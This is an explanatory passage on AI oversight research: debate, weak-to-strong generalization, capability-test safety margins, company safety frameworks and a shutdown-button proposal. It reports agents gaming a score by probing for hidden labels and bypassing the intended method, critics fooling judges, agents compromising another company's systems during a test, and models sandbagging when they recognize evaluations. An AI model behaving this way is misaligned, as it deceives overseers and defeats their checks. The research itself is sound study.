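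In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic. A model trained directly on the answer key reached 77.3 percent, so adding the critic closed 45 percent of the gap. Accuracy also stayed close to its peak, which matters because without a critic, a developer would have to stop training at the right moment and would need an answer key to know when that was.

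This success depended on limiting the critic's objections to 150 words. In early trials, the judge was biased toward long answers, so the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won almost every time. The researchers think that training with debate will produce models that fool the judge unless developers add restrictions like this one, although a short limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with baseless objections.

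How much the critic needs to train is also unclear. The research group Arcadia Alignment used a less demanding substitute for training. A model wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and the researchers favored those that were most persuasive to the judge. On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest made the answers less accurate, and adding a critic prevented this. Selecting more persuasive critiques made no measurable difference. By contrast, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found in preliminary trials that a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment tested only 28 questions and did no actual training, so a critic may need to improve only once the solver has had time to learn how to get past it.

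### Someone always knows the answer

In all of these experiments, somebody had to know the right answer to score the judge, and could also have explained it. A judge who hasn't read a story can read it, a layperson can look up the history of supersonic flight, and someone who can't solve a competition problem can go through the solution with a teacher. For human judges, the gap is therefore one of degree by construction. The experiments measure how well debate replaces this kind of help, but they don't test what happens when no such help exists.

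When the judge is a small AI model, the gap may be one of kind, because the model might never be able to follow a solution that the researchers understand, however patiently they explained it. On the questions with hidden texts, Kenton and colleagues found that all four judges, even Gemma 7B, did best when they had the text itself, so the gap there was one of degree. They didn't test whether a trusted explanation would have been enough for the judges on mathematics and logic.

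An experiment could come closer to a gap in kind by using questions that a small model, acting as judge, still gets wrong after reading an expert's best explanations. Debate would probably not lead the judge to the right answers, but researchers could learn how the judge fails. Developers would have a warning if it started to guess and reported low confidence, but not if it became confident in false answers, as the people questioning a single adviser did when they were wrong.

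### What trends across judges can show

A single experiment may not have to reproduce a superhuman system, because researchers can vary the gap in capability between overseer and system and look at the trend. Kenton and colleagues used judges of different strengths for this reason. If judges stayed as accurate when the debaters became more capable, this would be evidence that debate would still work with a somewhat larger gap than anyone has tested.

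Some of the trends are encouraging. Khan and colleagues compared many versions of their debaters and found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive advisers in consultancy made them less accurate. Persuasiveness seemed to improve accuracy only when both sides were argued. Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but the effect was smaller, and debaters differed little when the judge could see all the information.

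Other trends suggest that these methods work less well when the judge is weak. Gemma 7B gained nothing from debate, even with a hidden text. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the weakest judges did about 6 points better when advisers cooperated than when they debated, while stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words, and the model being trained learned to fool it sooner. Letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of this weakness. The human judges in the study by Carro and colleagues don't fit this pattern neatly, because they probably faced the largest gap and still benefited.

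These trends can show whether debate keeps working as a gap of degree widens, and they may reveal an approaching limit, but they can't show what happens past it. The overseer from the earlier example can keep seven interdependent facts in mind. Researchers might test her on arguments that require three to seven facts and find that debate helps each time. Extrapolating from those results would predict that debate also helps with eight, where she can no longer follow the argument. Weaker judges may reach such a limit earlier, which makes them useful as a warning, but their limit doesn't show where the human one is.

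Kenton, Janzer and colleagues defend their experiment differently. They accept that when people oversee superhuman AI, the failures may be qualitatively different from those that occur when one model oversees a similar one. But they argue that if developers use each generation of models to judge the next, the gap at each stage may resemble the one in their experiment. Their judge could solve 66.7 percent of the problems alone, and the model it helped to train reached 74.7 percent. This is evidence about one small step, and the researchers had an answer key that showed when the judge was being fooled. Developers who repeated the step often enough would eventually reach problems for which they had no key.

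## Weak-to-strong generalization

Unlike recursive reward modeling and debate, which try to improve the overseer's judgments, weak-to-strong generalization trains the stronger system on her imperfect judgments and tries to keep it from learning her mistakes. The hope is that a large pretrained model can already make the relevant distinction, such as between safe and dangerous code, so the overseer only has to indicate which distinction she means. She doesn't have to follow the system's reasoning, so the method might work across a wider gap in ability than debate can.

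### The original experiments

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) tested this idea at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human overseer. They trained the small model, the teacher, on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers and used its score as the ceiling for what they could expect from the student.

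They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the ceiling is 80 percent and the student scores 70 percent, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. A student with a high PGR can still be unreliable, and the one in this example is wrong 30 percent of the time.

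The models were base versions from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. The researchers tested them on chess puzzles, 22 language tasks with yes-or-no answers, and reward modeling, which here meant predicting which of several ChatGPT answers people would prefer. Students nearly always beat their teachers, but by how much depended on the task.

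| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of a larger student with the same teacher | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2 even at very wide gaps, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rose | Rewarding the student's confidence |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, and above 0.4 at some small gaps | PGR fell | Intermediate models |
| Reward modeling | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | PGR stayed roughly constant | Extra training on conversations without ratings |

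These models are several generations old, but the poor result on reward modeling still matters because developers use reward models to align chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human judgments would probably not be enough for superhuman models.

Ordinary training penalizes the student whenever its answer differs from the teacher's label. The researchers added a second term, called a confidence loss, that reinforces the student's confident answers even when they contradict the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, but it made small students slightly worse. Because the confidence loss gives less weight to the teacher's labels and more to the student's answers, it helps only if the student's confident answers are usually right. If a student were confidently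 wrong about what people want, the confidence loss would reinforce its mistake.

On the chess puzzles, the researchers also tried placing two models of intermediate size between the teacher and the largest model. The teacher labeled examples for the first, the first for the second, and the second for the largest model. PGR rose, especially for the largest students. The same approach helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modeling. The researchers suggest that this is because chess was the only task on which a wider gap between teacher and student lowered PGR.

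Burns and colleagues describe two ways in which their experiments may be easier than overseeing a superhuman system. First, future models may imitate human errors more easily. Suppose an overseer labels thousands of numbers as prime or not prime, and she believes 91 is prime. A student model trained on her labels could learn which numbers are prime or which numbers look prime to people, and the second rule fits her labels better. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing may know both rules. The students in these experiments had no comparable training in imitating small models, and larger students agreed with their teachers less often than smaller ones did.

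The second difference is that the tasks, or something close to them, were probably in the models' pretraining data. People often discuss simple science questions online, so the student may only have needed a reminder of what it had read. Nobody has written down the answers to questions beyond human ability. To remove this advantage, the researchers used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to label pictures for a newer model that had learned from images without any labels. PGR was between about 0.4 and 0.6. This is evidence that a student can draw on concepts it has worked out for itself, although people have these particular concepts too.

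### Why a student can beat its teacher

Suppose a student model has seen many photographs of two beetle species and can tell them apart, but has not learned which one destroys crops. A teacher labels each photograph "pest" or "harmless" and gets 60 percent right, with its mistakes scattered at random. No simple rule would let the student reproduce those mistakes, but it can match most of the labels by giving all beetles of one species the same label. If it learns that rule, it will be right nearly every time.

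*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) develops a general theory in which a student can outperform its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes. A strong model treats similar examples alike, so the correct labels around a wrong one can outweigh it. This doesn't work if the mistakes follow a pattern that the student can represent. For example, if the teacher labels every large beetle a pest, the student may learn to judge by size.

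Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, calculated how much the student gains. For tasks where the answer is a number and error is the average squared difference, they proved that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit,

where the misfit is the error that remains between the trained student's answers and the teacher's labels. The result is easiest to see as geometry. Imagine that each possible set of answers is a point in space, and that the sets the student can learn form a flat plane. The correct answers lie on the plane, and the teacher's labels lie above it. Training moves the student to the point on the plane closest to the labels, so the labels, the student and the correct answers form a right triangle. If the labels are 5 units from the correct answers and 3 units from the plane, the student ends up 4 units from the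 correct answers. The squared errors are 25 for the teacher and 16 for the student, and the difference of 9 is the misfit.

The proof assumes that the student can represent the correct answers and that, if it can learn two sets of answers, it can also learn their average. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification and partly relaxed the second assumption.

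Without the first assumption, disagreement with the teacher is no longer a sign of improvement. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, construct two cases with the same teacher labels and the same resulting student, but different correct answers. The student's average squared error is 3 lower than the teacher's in one case and 1 higher in the other. An overseer can't determine which case she is in from any amount of unlabeled data. She needs some correct answers, and on questions beyond human ability she may have none.

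Li and Cai also show that an overseer's accuracy doesn't determine how useful her labels are. In another pair of cases, both teachers have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The student filters out mistakes that it can't represent and inherits those that it can, so an overseer who makes many mistakes the student can't represent may be a better teacher than one who makes a few that it can.

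A student can even learn to answer questions its teacher can only guess at. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) studied a simplified image task with easy and hard clues. For example, a dog's face might be an easy clue and its tail a hard one. The teacher can use only faces, but it correctly labels most pictures that show both clues. From those pictures, the student can learn what a dog's tail looks like and then recognize a dog from the tail alone, even though the teacher is right only half the time on such pictures. Their proof that this works requires enough pictures with both clues, because those pictures connect the clue the teacher can use to the one it can't.

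### Too few labels and too many

In the beetle example, each label is a vote on which species is the pest. Suppose the teacher is right only 51 percent of the time. With 101 labels, the majority vote is right about 58 percent of the time, and with 10,001 labels, about 98 percent of the time. A very weak teacher can therefore train an excellent student if it supplies enough labels and its mistakes are independent.

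Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, proved a more striking version of this result for a simplified mathematical model. As the problem grows, the teacher's accuracy approaches 50 percent. The student's accuracy approaches 100 percent if the number of labels grows fast enough, but falls toward 50 percent if it grows too slowly. The student can succeed even though it could reproduce the teacher's labels perfectly, mistakes included, because the correct pattern stands out more strongly in its representation of the data than in the teacher's.

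The switch between these outcomes is completely sharp only in the limit of an infinitely large problem. In a finite problem, such as the beetle problem, the student's probability of success rises gradually as labels accumulate. The teacher's accuracy also falls to chance only in that limit. At any finite size, the teacher can still be slightly better than chance, and its many labels add up to a useful signal.

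But more labels don't always help. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) studied linear models and found conditions under which the student beats its teacher only with an intermediate number of labels. The student learns too little about the correct answers if it has too few labels, and also learns the teacher's mistakes if it has too many. They cite experiments on language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding labels eventually removed the student's advantage, even across a large capability gap.

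Training for too long on the same labels has a similar effect. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports that students started to copy their teachers' mistakes before finishing one pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment improved the results significantly, but the researchers needed correct answers to find that moment. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against overtraining and adds that the teacher should be well calibrated, meaning that answers it considers 70 percent likely are right about 70 percent of the time.

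### How much pretraining the student needs

A student can benefit from a weak teacher only if the student already represents the relevant concept. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigates when this happens during pretraining. The researchers trained one student from each of 154 Pythia checkpoints and 317 OLMo checkpoints, saved from two models with about 7 billion parameters each. The teachers, models with about 1 billion parameters, labeled which of two chatbot answers was more helpful or more harmless. The researchers then checked whether each student beat its teacher.

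Students from the earliest checkpoints did not, including roughly the first fifteen from Pythia. Accuracy then rose and eventually leveled off, with some fluctuation. Yao and colleagues call this a phase transition, a term from physics for a sudden change such as water freezing. But they also write that accuracy improved "progressively" on the helpfulness data, and that it rose rapidly and then plateaued on the harmlessness data. They did not test whether accuracy jumped. Their results support a threshold in pretraining, but not the claim that the student's accuracy changes abruptly there.

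A smooth curve can appear to have a threshold because the researchers count the effect as present only once the student beats its teacher. Suppose the teacher scores 60 percent and students from five successive checkpoints score 50, 54, 58, 62 and 66 percent. The effect appears between the third and fourth checkpoints, although the score rose by four points every time. Emergent abilities in general raise the same question of whether a threshold results from how the effect is defined.

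Even the mathematical threshold in the paper doesn't require a jump. Yao and colleagues model pretraining as a search for the main pattern in noisy data. Let λ be the strength of the pattern and α the number of training examples per dimension of the data. If αλ² is below 1, the search finds essentially nothing. Above 1, the overlap between the pattern it finds and the true one is

√((αλ² − 1)/(αλ² + 1)),

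where 0 means no overlap and 1 a perfect match. With α = 1, the overlap is 0 at λ = 1, about 0.31 at λ = 1.1 and about 0.77 at λ = 2. It rises very steeply just past the threshold, but it passes through every value on the way.

The researchers also tested whether a simple linear rule could read the correct answer from a model's internal activity. In three of four comparisons, the accuracy of this rule predicted the student's later success better than pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. A developer might use such a rule to decide whether a model is ready to learn from a weak overseer. But fitting the rule requires correct labels, so the developer couldn't fit one on questions nobody can answer.

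Unlike most requirements of oversight methods, this threshold makes a more capable system easier to supervise, at least at first. A weak student may fail because it lacks the concept. Once it has the concept, further gains in capability may only widen the gap between it and its supervisor.

### Wider gaps and shared mistakes

The evidence on wider gaps is mixed. In the OpenAI experiments, increasing the student's size lowered PGR in chess but raised it on language tasks. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) found both effects on a single type of task, writing open-ended answers to users' requests. A 7-billion-parameter student gained more from a teacher of its own size than from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. But it also gained more from a 3-billion-parameter teacher than a 3-billion-parameter student gained from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The gain increases with both the teacher's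 quality and the student's ability to learn from it.

These experiments also show that weak supervision can make a student worse. One student, a version of Qwen2.5 that already followed instructions, had an average win rate of 35.2 percent on two benchmarks. Training it on answers from a smaller version reduced this to 23.4 percent, and a method that used a confidence loss reached only 25.3 percent. The paper's own method raised the win rate to 52.7 percent. It compares the small model before and after training on preferences, and favors words that this training made more likely. The student thus learns from how its teacher improved and copies fewer of the teacher's weaknesses.

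Goel and colleagues trained larger "student" models on labels from smaller "teacher" models, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from their teachers', so size isn't the only difference that matters. A teacher that is weaker overall may still have knowledge the student lacks, and its labels can pass that knowledge on. If both models make the same mistakes, the teacher's labels only reinforce them.

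To measure how alike two models are, one has to allow for agreement by chance, since two accurate models will agree on most questions even if they have nothing else in common. The measure that Goel and colleagues used builds on an earlier one called error consistency:

k = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their mistakes were independent. For two models that are each 80 percent accurate, c_exp is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they are right or wrong together on 84 percent of questions, k is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. The newer measure also accounts for whether the models choose the same wrong answer and how much probability they assign to each option.

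This is a problem for developers who want to bridge a wide gap with intermediate models, because neighboring models in the chain are likely to share blind spots even though each step is smaller. The chess experiments show that intermediate models can still help, but those experiments had an answer key that would have revealed any mistakes passed down the chain.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

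In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had found much better training methods for this problem than its researchers had. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters, the student had 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97, which means their best student did almost as well as one trained on correct answers. Their work took five days and 800 combined hours, and cost about $18,000.

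The researchers tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and programming problems. One worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, where it relied on judgments that the student was bad at making. The researchers also tried one of the agents' better methods, which had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the larger model knew, because they asked it only to choose between two answers without reasoning first. The method may still work at that scale, but there is no evidence yet that it does.

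The agents also had help that an overseer of a superhuman system would lack. They could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR score each time. Some worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. On the programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, bypassing both the teacher and the student. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones. Even agents that didn't cheat used the score to decide which ideas to pursue, and calculating that score requires an answer key.

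The researchers chose the two models partly because the teacher did better than chance on their tests. One of the agents' most successful methods, with a PGR of 0.93, depends on this. It searches inside the student for a consistent way of ranking pairs of answers, without using any labels. This can separate the better answers from the worse ones, but it doesn't show which group is better. The method then chooses the direction of the ranking that agrees with most of the teacher's labels, much as the student in the beetle example needed to know only which species was the pest.

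### A teacher at chance

Bayes' rule shows why a teacher at chance can't supply even that much. Suppose the student considers two possibilities, that species A is the pest or that species B is. Each label the teacher gives multiplies the odds between them by

P(label | A is the pest) / P(label | B is the pest).

If the teacher is right 51 percent of the time, a label of A multiplies the odds in favor of A by 51/49, or about 1.04, and these small changes accumulate over thousands of labels. If the teacher is right exactly half the time regardless of the photograph, the ratio is 50/50, or 1, and the odds stay the same however many labels there are. Labels from a teacher that is right only 40 percent of the time are still useful if the student has this figure, because it can then treat each label as evidence for the opposite answer. But if the student treats the teacher as better than chance,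 more labels raise its confidence in the wrong answer.

A student can score well even when its teacher's labels are no better than chance, if it would have given the right answers anyway. The method Anthropic tried on Sonnet 4 estimates how reliable each of the teacher's labels is and combines the label with the student's own answer. As the labels become less reliable, the result moves toward the student's original answer. If the labels are at chance, the overseer contributes nothing to the result and cannot correct the student when it is wrong.

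The earlier example of an overseer who can keep seven interdependent facts in mind shows what a difference in kind between an overseer and a system could look like. If an argument requires eight and can't be split, she may only be able to guess whether it is sound, and more time or explanation doesn't help. If all the arguments she has to label are like this, her labels contain no information the student can learn from.

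An overseer who performs at chance may still differ from the stronger system only in degree. A person with no medical training may have to guess when reading X-rays but become good at it after a course, so that gap is one of degree. An overseer who can't follow an argument at all, on the other hand, may still judge arguments better than chance by noticing that careless ones tend to contain spelling mistakes. Weak-to-strong training could then work across a difference in kind, but the student might learn to judge spelling instead of soundness.

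The result by Oh and colleagues suggests that the overseer might do better to label only arguments with seven facts or fewer, which she judges well, and hope that the student applies the same standard of soundness to longer ones. The student would have to treat soundness as one concept across both groups, rather than learn a rule such as "sound enough to convince her." The two rules could give different answers on the longer arguments. Researchers could not use the student's PGR on those arguments to find out which rule it had learned, because they would need the correct answers to calculate it.

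## Capability evaluations and the spacing between tests

An overseer who can't follow a system's reasoning may still see what the system can do. If an AI system attacks a web browser, for example, she can check whether its commands ran on the computer without understanding how the attack worked. Capability evaluations, which test systems for dangerous abilities such as helping someone build a biological weapon, rely on this. When results alone are enough to show whether a system has an ability, the method can work even if the system differs from the overseer in kind. But developers run these tests at intervals, so they have to assume that capability doesn't grow too much between tests.

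### Arguing from a failed test

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes how Google DeepMind tests models for dangerous capabilities. Researchers work out how someone could use a model to cause severe harm and which capabilities that would take. They choose tasks that represent those capabilities and set a score at which misuse could occur. If a model scores lower, they argue that it can't cause the harm and needs no safeguards against it. They call this argument an inability safety case. If the model scores higher, they have to show that their safeguards work, which is harder. Experts can try to break the safeguards and measure how difficult that is, but the researchers say they don't yet know how to estimate the overall risk from that difficulty.

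A failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one, because a model that fails to write a working attack might succeed with better instructions or tools. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore treats the result of any one-time test as a lower bound on what people could later get the model to do. To make the bound as high as possible, the company tests versions that rarely refuse requests, at their most capable settings and with the best supporting software available.

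The number of attempts matters too. If a model fails a task 30 times in a row, the developer still can't rule out a 5 percent success rate, because a model with that rate would fail all 30 attempts about one time in five (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). An attacker who tried 100 times with such a model would have a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

### The size of the safety margin

Even a perfect test shows only what a model could do on the day of the test. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses two thresholds to address this. A Critical Capability Level is the point at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets an alert threshold below it, with a safety margin between the two, to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

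Let D be the dangerous level, A the alert threshold, r the fastest rate at which capability can grow and T the time between tests. A model that scores just below A could reach A + rT before anyone tests it again. The margin must therefore satisfy

D − A > rT.

Suppose the dangerous level is 100, capability grows by at most 5 points a month, and the developer tests every three months. Capability could rise 15 points between tests, so the margin must be more than 15 points and the alert threshold must be below 85. If the developer set the threshold at 90, a model could score 89, pass, and reach 104 by the next test.

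The margin also has to cover the time the developer needs to respond. If the developer takes two months to build safeguards and continues training in the meantime, the model could gain another 10 points. And if the test can underestimate a model by 5 points, the margin has to cover those as well. With L for the response time and e for the largest underestimate, the condition becomes

D − A > r(T + L) + e.

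The alert threshold now has to be below 70. A developer who stops training as soon as the alert goes off can leave out L. Testing more often shortens only T, so even a developer who tested continuously would need a margin of more than 15 points to cover the response time and the underestimate.

More frequent tests don't help when a model's capability jumps with no intermediate version to test. If a model goes from 80 to 110 this way, the developer can test it just before and just after, but no testing schedule gives a warning unless the margin is larger than the jump.

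### Approximate continuity

The Google DeepMind paper's assumption of approximate continuity in inputs rules out large jumps in general capability but not small ones. The researchers' example of a large jump is a single step from current chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete. If that happened, they think they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

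They find it plausible that automated research will speed up progress, so they don't assume that capabilities will grow gradually over time. A developer can allow for this by spacing tests according to how much the inputs have grown. If each doubling of the inputs adds at most 5 points to a test score, a margin of just over 15 points covers three doublings, however long they take.

Response time is harder to adjust. If inputs double every week and safeguards take two months to build, capability could rise by more than 40 points in that time. The developer would have to stop training or respond much faster. The researchers suggest that AI systems may take over more of the safety work so that people can still notice and react to new problems. But the developer would then need some other method to oversee those systems.

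The plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* can tolerate surprises that are not too large, too frequent or too general. Suppose a developer adds 10 points to its safety margin to allow for surprises. A surprise of 8 points does no harm, but one of 12 could take a model past the dangerous level, and so could two of 8 points between tests. A surprise in chemistry alone leaves the margins for hacking and manipulation intact, while a general one uses up part of every margin at once and may also make the model better at getting around safeguards.

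The researchers draw two conclusions from continuity. The first is that they can test their approach as they go and find assumptions that fail only in more capable systems. The second is that their approach "does not need to be robust to arbitrarily capable AI systems." They plan for capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, and leave more powerful ones for later. Their paper covers systems as good as the top 1 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves out the new risks of superintelligence.

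Postponing work on those risks makes sense only if developers will be able to deal with them later, and continuity doesn't guarantee this. The researchers see no fundamental obstacle to AI surpassing human ability. They say AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any person's. A developer could move in small steps toward a system that differs in kind from its overseers, see each step in the test results, and still have no way to oversee that system. The warning from the tests would then be useful only if the developer were willing to stop.

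### What triggers a new test

Developers turn this reasoning into rules in their safety frameworks. A sample framework from METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI systems, sets points at which to run lighter and full tests and includes safety margins. Leading companies' actual rules vary more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centers on published risk reports, while OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework alongside its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations.

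| Company | What triggers a new assessment | How it allows for uncertainty or growth |
|---|---|---|
| Google | The first external release of a new frontier model, and later versions if they are materially more capable and this could undermine the case for accepting the risk | Alert thresholds, which it may adjust, and more frequent tests if progress speeds up |
| OpenAI | Every frontier model it plans to release, major new agents (including internal ones), major changes in how people can use a model, and minor updates with unexpectedly large gains | It has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out |
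| Anthropic | A risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal one poses significantly greater risks | Written arguments about risk instead of a fixed margin |

Google uses simpler checks to decide when to run a full assessment. After training an existing model further, staff may look at features such as its size and its general benchmark scores to judge whether it has changed enough to need one. A model that improved only at virology might not stand out on those benchmarks. Google may also run short versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities, which would be more likely to catch such a change. Google DeepMind (2024) described the aim as testing often enough to have warning before a model reached a critical level.

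Anthropic's schedule governs when the company publishes its analysis, and the company may test more often. If it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analyzed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches this conclusion, so the public also depends on the company noticing the greater risk promptly.

Anthropic and OpenAI also have thresholds for the speed of progress. One of Anthropic's is met if the rate of progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research. If computing power and better algorithms normally produce the equivalent of a 9-fold increase in scale in a year, a doubled rate would produce an 81-fold increase, because two years of progress would fit into one. One of OpenAI's is met if progress takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024, such as a new generation of models in four weeks, and that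 pace lasts for several months. If growth were five times as fast in the earlier example, a 15-point margin would last 18 days instead of three months.

OpenAI calls this measure a lagging indicator. If each generation took four weeks and the company waited three months to confirm the acceleration, about three generations would pass in the meantime. The framework also includes a leading indicator, an AI agent that is better at research than any human scientist, which could give an earlier warning.

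### What happens after an alarm

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The current policy separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says it would still strongly consider pausing to improve safety.

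Google's framework requires staff to assess how close the model is to the critical level and plan a response, which is usually to add safeguards. If the model is far from that level and the risks are acceptable, the plan may instead include changing the alert threshold. Changing it is reasonable if the original was too cautious, but a developer under pressure to release a model would have an incentive to decide that it was. Google can also limit who uses a model. In September 2026 it withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

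OpenAI's framework has two levels of danger. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, while a model at the Critical level needs them during development. In cybersecurity, the Critical level includes finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and building working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI released its first model at the High level for cybersecurity in February 2026. On August 7, after a few days of tests on a forthcoming model called Astra, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra was at the Critical level.

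The framework calls for a halt to further development at that level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, the company paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the largest planned training run. OpenAI took these measures partly in response to a separate incident, not involving Astra, in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test had compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

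On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was at the Critical level and reported that the large training run had restarted on August 28. The company released Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

The tests therefore gave a warning before release, but not early enough for OpenAI to have all its safeguards ready. On August 18, a significant amount of work on Astra was still on hold while the company moved it to more secure environments. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but on August 18 it was still planning the update. Because OpenAI paused some of the work, the time it took to respond used up less of the margin.

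This episode doesn't show that capability jumped. High and Critical are neighboring levels, so a model close to the boundary can cross it by improving only slightly. Astra scored 100 percent on one public benchmark for building attacks, so that benchmark couldn't measure how much further its ability went. OpenAI was also concerned that Astra might have seen the benchmark's material during training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on the new test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

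### A proof that assumes no jumps

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) makes the need for intermediate systems explicit. It proposes giving an AI system the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of helping people. The system runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are barriers that separate it from other computer systems. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, with a shutdown button just outside it. A system that can't get out does useful work, while one with worrying capabilities gets out and presses the button. For example, a developer who worries about a system gaining unrestricted access to the web could create a website that shuts the system down as soon as it visits.

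Conitzer describes each system by a list of scores, one for each capability. For every dangerous list c, he assumes that there is a list a, with a lower score for every capability, such that:

- any system at a or above can get out of the inner sandbox;
- developers will at some point test a system b, where a < b < c, and finish testing it before they try a stronger one;
- system b will immediately press the button;
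- developers will then stop creating stronger systems.

Under these assumptions, developers never create a dangerous system. Before creating one at c, they would have tested a system at b. That system would have pressed the button, so they would have stopped.

Suppose there is only one capability, systems become dangerous at 100, and any system above 70 can escape the inner sandbox. A developer who builds systems at 50, 65 and 90 gets a warning at 90. A developer who goes from 65 to 110 gets no warning, because none of the systems falls between 70 and 100. If each system is less than 30 points above the previous one, at least one has to fall in that range. The gap between the two levels plays the same role as Google's safety margin. Conitzer says developers need "fair warning."

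He considers the assumptions strong and states them to show what could go wrong. The developer has to foresee every dangerous capability and ensure that each one lets the system out of the inner sandbox. Otherwise a system might become dangerously persuasive without being able to reach the button. People might also respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again, which would defeat its purpose.

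The proof sets no limit on how far a system can exceed its overseers' understanding, because they only need to see whether it pressed the button. But the system must have pressing the button as its goal. This gives Conitzer's system a reason to reveal what it can do, which a system in an ordinary test may have a reason to hide. He acknowledges that training might produce a system that appears to have this goal during evaluations but doesn't pursue it elsewhere.

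### Models that recognize a test

A safety margin assumes that test scores rise when capability does. This can fail if a model recognizes that it is being tested and deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose four successive versions of a model fail on purpose whenever they recognize a test:

| Version | Real success rate | Share of tests it recognizes | Measured success rate |
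|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% | 24% |
| 4 | 80% | 75% | 20% |

Capability rises by the same amount each time and no version recognizes every test, but the developer sees almost no change in the scores. The underestimate e in the margin formula has grown from 0 to 60 percentage points. More frequent tests would produce scores that are misleading in the same way.

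OpenAI's framework proposes either finding a test that overcomes sandbagging or using a cautious upper bound on the model's real ability. In this example, a developer could count every recognized test as a success. The fourth version would then score 20 + 75 = 95 percent, which is too high but safer than 20 percent. The developer would need to know how often the model recognizes tests, and a model might hide that too.

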